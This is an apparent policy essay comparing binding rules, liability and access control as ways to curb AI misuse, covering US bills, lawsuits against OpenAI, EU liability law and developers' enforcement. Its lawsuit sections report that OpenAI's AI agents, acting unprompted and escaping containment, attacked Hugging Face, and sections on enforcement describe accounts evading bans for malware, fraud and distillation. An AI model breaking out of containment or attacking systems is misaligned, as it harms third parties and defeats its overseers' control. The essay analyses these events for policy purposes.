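The FRONTIER Act's details may change. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Obernolte has not formally joined the updated version. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports for frontier models. Much of Anthropic's draft would have done the same, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also have overridden state laws. By December,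 however, all three proposals in Congress left stronger state laws in place.

The fines may be too small to satisfy the penalty condition. A developer that needs a licensed verifier under the July text has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $9 million a day. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, a single continuing violation would cost it at most $200,000 a day in expected fines, roughly 2 per cent of that spending. A company that could gain several weeks on a rival might well accept this. The Attorney General could raise the cost by pursuing several violations at once. An earlier bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, would have made $1 million a day the minimum fine instead of the maximum, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Losing 90 days of sales would probably worry a large developer more than either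 fine.

### Objections to binding rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Large companies can use it to secure rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly supported licensing for powerful frontier models, and OpenAI could obtain a costly licence more easily than a start-up could. Companies can also ask for rules that barely affect them. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credited Anthropic with proposing a test that courts could enforce, but warned that regulated parties "tend to set the bar where the proposer can clear it".

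This is a serious objection to particular bills, but it doesn't favour voluntary guidelines, since a company has even more control over rules it writes for itself. Rep. Sara Jacobs made a similar point in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Anthropic's draft also had less influence than its critics feared. Within days of the leak, the company's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The proposals that members of Congress released over the next two months were stronger.

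Capture could still happen later, through the verifiers. The July FRONTIER Act would require them to show their independence from the AI industry, and Congress's auditors would report on this every year. But there are only about five frontier developers, so a verifier that offended one of them could lose a large share of its potential income. Government evaluators wouldn't have that problem, although they might come to sympathize with the developers they worked with, or hope to be hired by them.

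Small firms might struggle with rules that large firms can easily afford. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress to create an AI safety office stated that new requirements should not "bar new entrants". The FRONTIER Act addresses this concern by giving larger developers more duties. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the act focuses on a "handful of companies".

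Exempting small developers weakens protection against misuse, because someone planning harm can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. The July text requires the regulator to review the size thresholds at least every two years, but allows it only to raise them. If dangerous models became cheaper to build, the regulator would need a new law from Congress before it could cover them.

The objection that government lacks expertise is harder to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a compulsory check before release is only as binding as the agency behind it is capable, and here that agency is CAISI, the small federal testing body. The July FRONTIER Act relies on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that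 the act creates this office in a single line among its definitions, and that the office would then have 180 days to write several sets of rules.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that Congress can't just pay CAISI to run the necessary tests "because the tests don't exist yet". Researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. The article proposes licensing private verifiers to draw investment and talent into the science of testing. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, also favours a competitive market, with verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes".

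Freedman and Bullock disagree about what verifiers would compete on. A verifier that risks its licence whenever it approves a poorly protected model has a reason to compete on accuracy, while one that only has to please the company paying it will probably compete on price and convenience. Freedman's argument therefore fits the FRONTIER Act much better than Anthropic's draft.

Others think the government can do the work itself. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are so few developers, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing examiners inside AI companies, as federal regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants, and cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons factories. Compulsory testing might also build expertise.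 One stated purpose of Hawley's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, was to give Congress the empirical data it needed for oversight.

These replies take time to put into practice. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The FRONTIER Act might be no faster, because the largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier, starting when the regulator licensed the first one with room for clients. The lack of good tests also makes approval before release especially difficult. If nobody knows what evidence is sufficient, the regulator must either hold back useful models or approve them without a sound basis. An emergency order needs evidence of one serious danger, which is easier to provide than proof of general safety.

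The last common objection is that developers will move to other jurisdictions. In the game, the fine applied to both companies. If B is abroad and cannot be fined, A keeps its safeguards and earns 6, while B skips them and earns 13. American politicians worry especially about losing ground to foreign adversaries, and the 2024 bill called for the domestic industry to keep its advantage over them.

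A developer couldn't escape the July FRONTIER Act just by moving its headquarters overseas, because the Act covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a large enough model. It would still have to comply if it wanted American customers, and few developers could afford to give them up. The law would be much harder to enforce against a foreign developer that had no business in the United States and published an open-weight model. An American court might fine the developer but would struggle to collect the money, and anyone planning harm could still download the model. The amount of misuse a national law could prevent would then depend on how far the best models outside its reach lagged behind the ones it covered.

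## The case for punishing misuse and compensating harm

If someone commits fraud with a foreign open-weight model, their own country can prosecute them even when it can't reach the developer. As the privacy group EPIC put it in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, "No law has an AI exemption." Supporters of punishing misuse and compensating harm therefore see little need for new rules on the models themselves.

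Existing criminal law covers most of the misuse that worries people, including fraud, hacking, harassment and weapons offences. The US wire fraud statute dates from 1952 and applies to telephone fraud whether the caller clones a voice or imitates it. Because such laws prohibit what the offender does, legislators don't have to guess which models will be dangerous, as they must when they regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them. These laws also require nothing of people who use the same models innocently.

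Prosecutors can punish misuse only if they catch the offender, and some fraudsters work from countries that won't extradite them. An attacker who expects to die also has little to fear from prison. Criminal law rarely reaches the developer, because helping with a crime is generally a crime only if the helper knew about it and meant to help. Most attempts to hold developers responsible therefore go through the civil courts, where a plaintiff can win by proving carelessness.

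### How a claim against a developer works

Suppose a man plans an arson attack with a chatbot's help, and the fire injures a shopkeeper. The arsonist has no money, so the shopkeeper sues the chatbot's developer for negligence. Under American law, she has to establish duty, breach, causation and damages.

*Duty* means that the developer owed her reasonable care. Companies generally have to avoid carelessly injuring people, but they don't usually have to protect strangers from other people's crimes. Courts make exceptions, for instance when a company's conduct increased the danger. The shopkeeper would argue that the developer did this by releasing a model that explains how to burn down a building. British Columbia makes a more ambitious argument in its suit over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the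 province alleges that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by warning police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT.

*Breach* means that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have. If rival models refuse such requests and this one didn't, she has a good argument. Her argument is weaker if the arsonist spent weeks disguising his questions.

Causation is probably the hardest step for a victim suing the developer of a chatbot that advised an arsonist. She must show that the chatbot made a difference, and the developer will reply that the arsonist could have found the same advice in a library or from another model. The developer will also argue that his decision to commit a crime broke the causal chain between its carelessness and her injury. Courts often accept this argument when nobody could have foreseen the crime. They are much less likely to accept it when the risk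 of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless, as when a hotel leaves a guest's lock broken and a burglar walks in.

*Damages* are the losses she can recover, such as medical bills and lost earnings. A fraud victim might struggle to recover hers even if her case is otherwise strong, because courts often reject negligence claims from strangers for purely financial losses.

Plaintiffs can add a product liability claim, which depends on whether the product was defective and may not require proof of carelessness. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines product liability claims over design and missing warnings with several negligence claims. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) calls such uses of the law novel. Its main example is a suit over a ChatGPT user's suicide, where no third person's crime complicates causation.

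### Guidelines and promises as evidence

No court will fine a developer merely for ignoring an ethical guideline, but the shopkeeper can use one to show what reasonable care required. An industry guideline that models should refuse requests for attack plans is some evidence that other developers considered the safeguard practical. The developer's own usage policy may help her more. A company that bans customers from planning violence with its model would struggle to claim that it never foresaw anyone trying. If it also promised to monitor for violent plans and then let the monitoring lapse, a jury may well conclude that it failed to meet its own standard.

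Such evidence isn't conclusive. A company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does, and one that follows its industry's customs can still lose in court. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry had not adopted radios.

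The Lines complaint also includes a claim for negligent undertaking, which means taking on the job of protecting others and doing it carelessly. A developer's lawyers might conclude that their client should promise less. Liability can therefore discourage the specific, checkable commitments that make a guideline useful, unless a law requires developers to publish their safeguards.

Like the FTC, a state can bring a deception claim against a company over a false promise. The state generally has to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead the public. In California, the state doesn't have to show that anyone lost money or got hurt, so it doesn't need to trace harm through another person's crime.

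California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought such a claim against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure, isolated environments with robust monitoring. The state alleges that the company instead broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. Hundreds of agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it.

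According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state wants a court order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits from the unlawful conduct, and $2,500 per violation. The fine depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If each time counted as one violation, the fine would be more than $200,000, but if the court counted each of a million misled users as a violation, it would be $2.5 billion.

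A deception claim doesn't work against a developer that openly admits its safeguards are weak, so California has added a public nuisance claim, which concerns the danger itself and lets a court order a company to remove it.

### The suits against OpenAI

California was the latest of several governments and groups to sue. None of these cases had produced a verdict by early December 2026, and only some concern misuse.

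| Who sued, and when | What the plaintiff alleges | Did a person misuse the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while concealing serious risks | In part; the complaint refers to two shootings |
| British Columbia, September 2026 | OpenAI failed to warn police about a school shooter | Allegedly |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, September 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | No |
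| Eight US states, October 2026 | ChatGPT harmed teenagers, misled adults and helped users plan attacks | In part |
| California, November 2026 | OpenAI tested dangerous agents without containing them and misled the public | No |

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia are suing OpenAI under consumer protection law. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then abused that trust, including by helping people plan mass shootings. They also accuse it of misleading people about how well it tests ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". It objected to California's suit on similar grounds. The company has a point, because a judgment binds only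 the defendant and its rivals may carry on as before.

Florida is asking for damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On 28 September the state also asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. If the court granted the injunction, Florida would get something like the outside checks Congress has been debating, but only for one company.

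LASST sued the next day over the Hugging Face breach, in which agents acted unprompted. The suit seeks injunctions, not damages. Bot Mutiny reports that the suit relies on California's computer crime law and on a newer state law, in force since January 2026. Under the newer law, a defendant can't escape liability by arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". This does little for victims of misuse, because a developer can still argue that a human criminal caused the harm. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST has to prove that it was injured itself, and points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the breach.

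A class action in northern California tests liability for misuse more directly. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser allege that people used xAI's Grok to turn family photographs into sexual images of children. They have also sued Stability AI, which released open-weight models that other companies allegedly used to build "nudify" apps. If that claim succeeds, a developer could be liable for what strangers do with a model it no longer controls.

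These cases could take years. In 2023, 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta over harm to young people. Meta settled with nearly every state in August 2026 for $18 billion and agreed to stronger child-safety measures, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A settlement like this can impose detailed safety duties without new legislation, but this one took three years, which is a long time in AI development.

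### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It replaces rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a defect contributed to the damage, a third party's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes.

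The last of these rules could help victims of misuse considerably. But they would still have to persuade a court that a model is defective if it helps a criminal, which the directive does not settle. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand would be liable for injuries to people but not for lost money, so the directive would not help most fraud victims. Only individuals can claim compensation, which would exclude a company like Hugging Face. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

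A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims, but the European Commission withdrew it. Brando Benifei, a centre-left member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). By late October, the centrist parties that support the Commission's president were divided over reviving the rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said a Green member who wanted the rules back.

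### When the threat of a lawsuit prevents harm

Liability compensates victims after the event, and it can also make people careful beforehand if they expect to pay for the damage they do. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell worked out when this is likely to succeed by comparing lawsuits with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

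Liability often works better than regulation when a company understands its product better than officials do. The threat of a lawsuit lets the company choose the most effective precautions, whereas a regulator may require the wrong ones. AI developers do know more about their products than officials, but without reliable safety tests they may also misjudge the risk. They can also withhold what they know. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A lawsuit gives the state another way to seek the records, because a court can order the company to produce them.

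Regulation has an advantage over liability when the possible harm is more than the actor could pay. An actor with $1 million in assets might carry out an activity that could cause $1 billion of harm, but a court could take only the $1 million, or 0.1 per cent of the harm. If the chance of that harm is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $10 million, so a $50,000 safeguard that removes the risk would benefit society far more than it costs. But the actor's own expected loss is only 1 per cent of $1 million, or $10,000, so it saves $40,000 on average by going without the safeguard.

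The chance of escaping a lawsuit makes this worse. If victims could identify and sue the actor only one time in five, its expected loss would fall to $2,000. Courts can correct for this by multiplying a wealthy defendant's damages by five, but that doesn't work against an actor that already has nothing left to pay.

A serious problem with AI misuse is that those responsible may escape liability. A pensioner who loses her savings to a cloned voice will seldom know which company's model produced it. Even a victim who knows may decide not to sue. Hugging Face knew who had attacked it and sought $100 million from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. But it had not gone to court by late September, and LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, gave this as a reason for suing in its place.

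Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only when someone is hurt and sues, while a regulator has to check safe products as well as dangerous ones. The saving is smaller for frontier AI, because a regulator would have only a handful of developers to check and a single lawsuit can occupy dozens of lawyers.

By these criteria, liability suits a large developer whose model causes moderate harm to people who can trace it, but it very poorly suits a small team with few assets and a dangerous open-weight model. An earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), found that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation, since regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape paying. A minimum standard would constrain the actor with $1 million, while liability would give a richer company reason to do more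 than the minimum if its model was unusually dangerous.

### Insurance

Insurance can deal with part of the payment problem by having developers pay premiums now against possible future losses. Good safeguards could lower those premiums, as good inspections do for nuclear operators. But if insurers can't tell good safeguards from bad ones, insurance may make matters worse, because an insured developer has less reason to be careful.

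The actor with $1 million would probably not buy enough insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 billion of harm is $10 million, which is ten times everything it owns, so it would do better to go uninsured and risk bankruptcy. Governments could make insurance compulsory, as they commonly do for drivers. The actor would then have to reduce the risk until it could afford the premium, or stop. This duty would bind the actor before release, and the insurer would take the regulator's role.

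Insurers would find misuse difficult to price because they set premiums from past claims, and there are few for AI. Thousands of criminals could also exploit the same flaw in a popular model in the same week, whereas car accidents mostly happen independently. Insurers generally refuse to cover harm that a policyholder intends, so they could insure a careless developer but not the criminal who takes advantage of the carelessness.

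### Harm that money can't repair

Critics object that punishment and compensation come too late. Although a court can make a company repay stolen savings, it can't bring back people who died in a chemical attack.

Supporters can fairly reply that sanctions also prevent some harm. Fear of punishment deters some offenders, and police can arrest people for an attempt or a conspiracy before anyone is hurt. Courts can also issue injunctions, which Florida and California are seeking against OpenAI, so a small incident can lead to safeguards against a larger one. But somebody has to discover the plot or the incident in time and persuade a judge that the danger is real.

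The case for punishment and compensation is weakest for the largest harms. Bankruptcy is the worst financial penalty a company can suffer, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a million deaths than to prevent a smaller disaster that would also bankrupt it. Legal threats may not deter a lone attacker who has no assets and no wish to survive. Punishment and compensation work much better for fraud and harassment, because these offences recur often enough for courts to learn from them and most victims survive and can bring a claim.

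## The case for controlling access to dangerous tools

An attacker who ignores guidelines and doesn't fear prison still needs resources, which may include an account with an AI company, a model with a particular ability, enough computing power, or a material such as a toxic chemical. Supporters of access control want providers to check who is asking before handing these over. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) compares this kind of prevention to payroll tax, which employers withhold before paying workers so that the tax office has fewer debts to chase.

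| What a misuser needs | Who can refuse it | What the refusal doesn't reach |
|---|---|---|
| An account with an AI company | The developer | People who use resold or stolen access |
| A sensitive ability, such as advanced biology | The developer, through a vetting programme | Open-weight models with the same ability |
| Computing power | Chip makers, cloud companies and governments | Models small enough to run on ordinary equipment |
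| A physical material | The supplier | Fraud, hacking and fake images, which need no material |

Checks on materials work well for weapons because a design for a toxin harms nobody until someone makes it. Some companies that make DNA to order, for example, screen the order and the customer. Urbina's team ran its own model, so if the team had wanted to make the molecules, a supplier might have been the only outsider who could have refused.

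Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include campaigners for a pause in AI development, want to control computing power to stop anyone from training a dangerously powerful model. They propose identity checks on buyers of advanced chips, a global register of the chips and limits on exports. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so these measures would do little to stop a fraudster who downloads an existing model. Most efforts to keep misusers away from AI therefore depend on the developer.

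### Usage policies and how developers enforce them

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can set a usage policy that tells customers what they may not do with the model. The developer trains the model to refuse forbidden requests, and can also run classifiers, automated filters that scan exchanges and block some of them. Staff then investigate suspicious accounts and close them. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators also try to identify who is behind the activity when the evidence allows.

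*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to develop malware. The researchers scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the user's intent and skill, the model's capacity to help, and the actual or likely damage. The share scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that year to 56 per cent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The study includes only people Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it can't show how many others escaped notice.

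Misusers are rare among a model's users, which makes them hard to pick out automatically. Suppose 100 of a developer's million users are misusers, and a classifier flags 99 per cent of them but also 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 99 misusers and 9,999 innocent people, so about 99 per cent of its flags will be wrong. The developer would lose thousands of customers if it banned every flagged account, and it would need staff and time to investigate each one first.

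A ban can also come after much of the damage is done. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Closing its accounts may have hindered its next attack but did not help the earlier victims.

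A model can refuse a harmful request only if it detects the harm, and some frauds are hard to detect from a single request. Anthropic found that a studio based in China had used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that claimed to be fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and the deception became clear only from the operation as a whole. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to other AI companies and to Apple and Google. Developers have an advantage over police here because they can cut off a service without identifying a suspect or finding a country willing to extradite him.

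### Vetted access to sensitive abilities

In biology, understanding a request perfectly may not be enough to prevent misuse. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that the CIA once stockpiled for assassinations, is also an essential tool for research on nerves. In two of the biology cases in Anthropic's report, expert researchers used Claude to work on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims. They were working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through, as intended, because the company built it to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe.

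Anthropic banned these accounts in May 2026, but for using Claude from a region where it doesn't offer the service. The company concluded that a classifier can't reliably judge intent in such technical work, and that "the only safe way" to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced the same difficulty when they defined a weapon by its purpose. A trusted-user programme addresses it by examining the person and their institution as well as the request.

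Such a programme already exists for hacking. On its most capable models, Anthropic blocks clearly prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware, in real time. It sends riskier requests that could come from attackers or defenders through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets network defenders continue their work. Anthropic also reports that other developers have taken similar steps for advanced biology.

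Vetting establishes who someone is much more reliably than what they will do. Urbina's team would probably have passed any reasonable check. A vetted scientist can also turn to crime later or lose control of a password, so the developer still has to monitor people it has approved. An institution's approval is little reassurance when the concern is the institution itself. One of the toxin researchers described work for a national research programme and told Claude to describe some proteins vaguely in progress reports.

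### Models that anyone can download

None of these checks works on an open-weight model, because the developer can't see what users ask, close their accounts or recall the copies. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,100 AI models trained on biological data, which found that fewer than 1.5 per cent had any safeguards against misuse. Most developers of these models are academics, who often lack the money and staff to build safeguards. Most of the models pose no substantial risk, so the figure overstates the danger.

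Hanke and colleagues propose moving the check to before the model is built. Developers would have to seek a review if they could reasonably expect the model to have a worrying ability, or if they planned to train it on sensitive data about pathogens. Reviewers could suggest leaving certain data out of the training or releasing the model only to approved users. Early review is feasible in biology because researchers often build a model for one purpose. The makers of EVEScape, for instance, set out to predict which viral mutations would escape the immune system. Early review would work less well for a general-purpose chatbot, whose developers may discover its abilities only after training.

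Another approach is to publish the model but attach conditions. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022, first circulated in 2020), Contractor, McDuff and colleagues complained that ethical guidelines for AI "are not directly enforceable" and proposed putting the same content into a licence, which would make it enforceable without new legislation. Anyone who used the model would accept a contract that forbade uses such as mass surveillance or fake media. If a user broke the contract, the owner could sue for breach of contract or for infringement of intellectual property.

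In 2022, the international research collaboration BigScience released its language model BLOOM under a licence of this kind, and Stability AI did the same with its image generator Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids using the model to exploit children or harass people. If the lawsuit against Stability AI is right that other companies built "nudify" apps on its open-weight models, such terms did not stop them. Other developers attach no such conditions. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that does not limit use.

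Contractor and colleagues warn that enforcing a licence depends on the owner, who has to detect a violation and then go to court or arbitration. An owner can't see what happens on a stranger's computer, and a contract won't deter an anonymous fraudster if the threat of prison doesn't. A licence is more useful against an identifiable business with something to lose, because the owner can sue it. But the right to sue belongs to the owner, who may have little reason to pay for a lawsuit when the victim is someone else.

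### Resold access and developers abroad

Misusers can also reach a closed model through someone else's account. Resellers sell access to people the developer has banned or doesn't serve, and the developer sees only the reseller's account. One account in Anthropic's biology cases served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

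The largest known users of such services are rival AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. It counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba alone between May and July, and when it banned one set of accounts, Alibaba moved to another. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its findings rest largely on records that only it can see.

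Distillation matters for misuse because the new model can acquire some of the old model's abilities without its safeguards. If the laboratory then lets anyone download the new model, someone who wants to misuse it no longer needs a reseller. A vetting programme therefore restricts access to a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model has the same ability, and distillation may shorten that time.

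The same report contains some evidence that safeguards change behaviour. Researchers at Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up. They switched to an older Claude model and one from another American company, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards protected Fable, but part of the copying effort moved to a competitor's model.

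Identity checks also reveal less when the account holder is a company passing on other people's requests. Anthropic says that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, asked whether a person under video surveillance was behaving abnormally, and apparently thought he was using Moonshot's model. Even a thorough check on the account's registered owner would have revealed nothing about him.

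Outside evidence also supports controlling access. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers were pairing widely available hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which software uses a model.) Security professionals originally built such tools to test defences, and one was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

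This is a serious problem for every rule that relies on the developer, including most of the bills in Congress. Access control can still be useful, because the attacks the NCSC described exploited familiar weaknesses. The NCSC found nothing new in them except their speed, scale, persistence and low cost, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. But if a frontier model could find entirely new weaknesses, a delay of even a few months would give defenders time to repair their systems.

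### When the customer is a government

A developer can ban a fraudster without much risk to itself. In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) to its usage policy. The department had used Claude in military operations since 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

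Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March he formally declared its products a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered their removal within 180 days.

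The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer on the uses themselves than their dispute suggests. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell as saying the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. But under a contract for any lawful use, the government would decide what was lawful and how much human involvement was enough. Anthropic wanted its own limits written down, arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

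A lawful military operation may not count as misuse, even when it kills people. The dispute is still a good test of a usage policy, because governments have capabilities that few criminals can match and can change what is lawful.

The courts have split over Hegseth's designation of Anthropic, which he made under two different laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, and rejected the claim of retaliation.

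The court's majority accepted the Pentagon's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. It also thought the department had reason to worry that Anthropic might redesign Claude to block work the contract allowed, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree.

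Anthropic has kept to its red line in that it never signed the term. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Its refusal doesn't stop the Pentagon from buying a model from a supplier with fewer conditions or running an open-weight one. Liu hopes the government's buying power will turn voluntary guidelines into rules, but here it put pressure on a company to drop a rule of its own. A smaller developer, or one that depended on defence contracts, might well have given in. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

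### Privacy, exclusion and private policing

Many people who dislike the Pentagon's methods still object to letting a company set such limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a company embedded in military systems can't keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Elected governments, unlike Anthropic, answer to voters for how they fight. ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil liberties groups, took Anthropic's side in a court filing that stressed how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect. If the law permits surveillance that most people would find alarming, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles left, though the supplier can change its mind.

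The same complaint applies to ordinary customers. A developer writes the usage policy, investigates suspected violations, decides the case and imposes the penalty, and a customer banned by mistake may have no independent body to appeal to. The developer's motives can also be mixed. Anthropic lists distillation, a way of copying a model, alongside fraud and biological misuse. Such copying can spread dangerous abilities, but it also creates cheaper competitors.

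Bank regulation is a partial model for controlling access to dangerous AI tools. Banks also check their customers, watch for suspicious payments and close accounts, but the law specifies what they must look for and regulators examine whether they do it. Most AI developers' checks on misuse have no such legal backing. Legislation could require every large developer to vet users of the most dangerous capabilities and let people appeal bans.

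Privacy is a harder problem because a developer can't enforce a policy without examining what people write. Anthropic considers it necessary to retain some customer data to offer advanced biology capabilities safely. It also notes that researchers inadvertently reveal secrets to Claude, and regards these disclosures as a useful warning for governments. They may be welcome when they concern a foreign weapons programme, but people also tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and politics. Lawsuits may push developers to monitor users more closely, since British Columbia's case against OpenAI centres on a failure to report a user to the police.

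Developers can limit the intrusion by leaving most of the scanning to software and asking for identification only when something looks wrong. Anthropic says its systems can require proof of identity when they detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. Weak enforcement isn't necessarily better for privacy, because some resellers log their customers' conversations and sell the logs to AI laboratories. Still, Anthropic sets its own limits on scanning and identity checks, and customers have to trust it to keep to them.

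Access control also shuts out people with good reasons to use a tool. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A ban on whole countries excludes all of these scientists to stop a few. Vetting individuals is fairer, but it favours people at well-known universities and companies over students, independent security researchers and laboratories in poor countries, who may struggle to prove they are legitimate.

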